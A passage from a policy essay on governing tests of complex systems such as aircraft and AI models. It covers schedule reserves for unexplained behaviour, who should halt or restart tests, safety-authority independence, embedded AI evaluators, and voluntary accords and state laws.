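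A programme could avoid arguing about each delay by agreeing in advance that an unexplained event adds time to the test schedule. For instance, the plan for the invented aircraft might give the team two weeks for each new kind of unexplained behaviour, and the delivery date would move automatically. The team would return any days it did not need.

The programme office would also need a reserve of time so that the extra weeks didn't disrupt everything else. It can use the Good-Turing estimate as a rough guide to the size. In the earlier example, four kinds of behaviour had appeared exactly once in 300 flights, so about 1.3% of further flights should show a new kind. If 200 flights remain, the team should expect two or three more new kinds. If these appear independently, a reserve for three will be enough about 72% of the time, and a reserve for five about 95% of the time. Each new kind adds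 two weeks, so the safer reserve is ten weeks.

A predictable system would need much less testing. If every kind of behaviour observed had appeared more than once, the estimate would be close to zero and a week or two might be enough. The schedule's length would then depend on how the system had behaved rather than on how confident its developers felt.

No weapon programme or AI developer appears to have published a schedule that automatically extends testing when behaviour is merely unexplained. The closest is the *General Environmental Verification Standard* from NASA's Goddard center, which requires spacecraft hardware to end its test programme with at least 350 hours of operation without a failure. A major hardware change cancels any earlier demonstration. A fault in hour 340 can therefore extend testing by up to two weeks without anyone having to request it. The stopping rules of Littlewood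 and Wright would also lengthen a test after each failure. But both approaches count failures, so neither would have extended testing because of the climbing turn, which was not a failure.

Automatic extra time could give a team that wants to finish on time a reason not to report anything odd. The programme could reduce this temptation by having software flag every flight that strays outside the written prediction, so that the extra time doesn't depend on somebody speaking up. It should also check whether the contract rewards on-time delivery. The Pentagon has paid F-35 contractors hundreds of millions of dollars in fees meant to encourage on-time delivery, according to GAO. If a fee like that depends on the original date, the contractor loses money whenever a surprise delays delivery, so the date for the fee has to move as well.

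### Who should decide to continue

Somebody still has to decide when the investigation has gone far enough. The table compares six people or bodies that might make that decision. The ratings are judgements, since no study has compared the six directly.

| Who decides | Knowledge | Independence | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test director | Best knowledge of the event | Low, because the job is to finish the tests | Seconds to hours | Clear, but mostly inside the organisation |
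| Programme manager | Good on design, cost and schedule | Low | Hours to days | Strong for delays, weaker for accidents that did not happen |
| Independent safety authority | Good if it has staff and data | High if someone else controls its budget | Hours to days | Clear if it has to sign |
| Senior executive | Depends on the briefing | Low to moderate | Days | High |
| Regulator | Often limited | High, unless it relies on the developer's staff | Weeks to months | Public and legal |
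| Outside evaluator | Strong on methods, weaker on the particular system | Moderate, since the developer often controls access | Days to weeks | Mainly reputation |

The test director has the best information in the first minutes, so they should be able to stop a test at once. But they are a poor choice to approve the restart, for the same reason that Uber's head of operations was a poor choice of safety manager.

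Contractors can be more optimistic than a programme manager. In an Army missile programme, the contractors reported that some critical technologies were more mature than the programme office found in its own assessment. Officials there were not certain why, but suggested that the contractors might have used a less restrictive definition. This is a good reason to check a contractor's account, though a manager who is strict about a supplier's work may be less strict about the programme's own deadline.

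DOT&E shows how fragile the independence of a safety authority can be, even if an independent authority looks like the best option in principle. Congress gave the office its powers in law, but the head of the department whose weapons it checks removed most of its staff with a two-page memo. The order also eliminated its senior deputy directors, whose rank gave them roughly the standing of a two-star general when dealing with the services, according to Military Times. A more junior officer may find it harder to get a general to listen to concerns about a test. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the office has enough authority over its own staffing.

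Senior executives can delay a programme, and they will have to answer for a disaster. But they know mainly what others tell them. The officials who made the final decision to launch Challenger had not heard about the engineers' objections. Before approving a restart, an executive should therefore receive any written dissent directly from its author, not in a summary by the programme manager.

Regulators are usually too slow to decide about individual test flights, and they may depend on the developer for information, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did with Boeing. But a programme can't overrule them. The Air Force is giving up some of that protection on the VC-25B, the next presidential aircraft, by taking over its airworthiness certification from the FAA, so the organisation that wants the aircraft will also decide whether it is airworthy. Programme officials told GAO that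 the change would give them more flexibility to deal with technical problems, and that the compressed time for testing was their biggest risk.

The experiments on executives who continued with failing products also support giving the decision to someone new to it. This strengthens the case for a safety authority or an outside evaluator over a test director or programme manager, but does not prove it, because someone new can also misunderstand a harmless result.

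### Many people to stop, few to restart

Different people should decide when to stop testing and when to restart it, because the two decisions call for different qualities. The decision to stop must be made quickly, and a mistaken stop delays the work by a few hours or days. There is time to think before restarting, and a wrong decision then could destroy the aircraft.

When many people have the power to stop a test, it is likely that one of them will use it. Suppose ten people are watching a flight and each has a 30% chance of noticing a real danger and stopping the flight. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them stops it is 97%. In practice the chance will be lower, because they are looking at the same screens and may all assume that a colleague will speak up.

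The drawback is false alarms. If each of the ten wrongly stops 2% of harmless flights, together they will stop about 18%. The team could accept this if someone independent can quickly clear a mistaken halt, as the safety officer apparently can under the Air Force procedure.

Requiring more signatures for a restart is less useful than it seems. If three people would each wrongly approve a dangerous restart 20% of the time, requiring all three to sign reduces the chance to under 1%, but only if they err independently. Three managers who have read the same briefing and report to the same boss may provide little more protection than one. Requiring two signatures from people with different information and different reasons to worry, such as the test director and a safety authority outside the programme, would be better.

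The person with the power to restart also needs to be able to refuse without proving that the system is dangerous, which nobody can do in the case of the climbing turn. If a hold lapsed unless the safety authority found a fault, the decision would in effect return to the programme.

### Embedded evaluators, the White House accord and state laws

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding independent evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported.

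Embedding evaluators in the company could solve the problem of having only a few days to test. An evaluator who works there for months can watch a model during training, learn what normal behaviour looks like and see odd results before anyone has summarised them. But a pledge to embed evaluators does not by itself let them halt a training run or block a release. They can warn the staff who have that power and, if their contracts permit it, the public.

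The evaluators' position would be much stronger if the company had to answer a written objection before continuing. Even then, a company that can end the evaluators' contracts has some influence over how often they object. Paying them from a shared industry fund and appointing them for fixed terms would reduce that influence.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so it gives neither the government nor the auditor legal power to stop a test. A board committee could stop one only if the company's own rules allow it.

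State laws are enforceable but mostly concern disclosure. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits before passing the bill. The attorney general can seek fines for violations, but the law gives no official the power to halt a test. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

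An audit requirement would not necessarily change this. Auditors usually check whether a company followed its own procedures, often months later. A company could pass by showing that it had recorded a strange event, discussed it and decided to continue, even if its reasons were poor. To give an auditor any control over a test in progress, a law would have to require the auditor's approval before the test restarts after a serious unexplained event. It would also have to specify who decides whether an event is serious, because a company deciding alone could avoid the requirement by calling the event minor.
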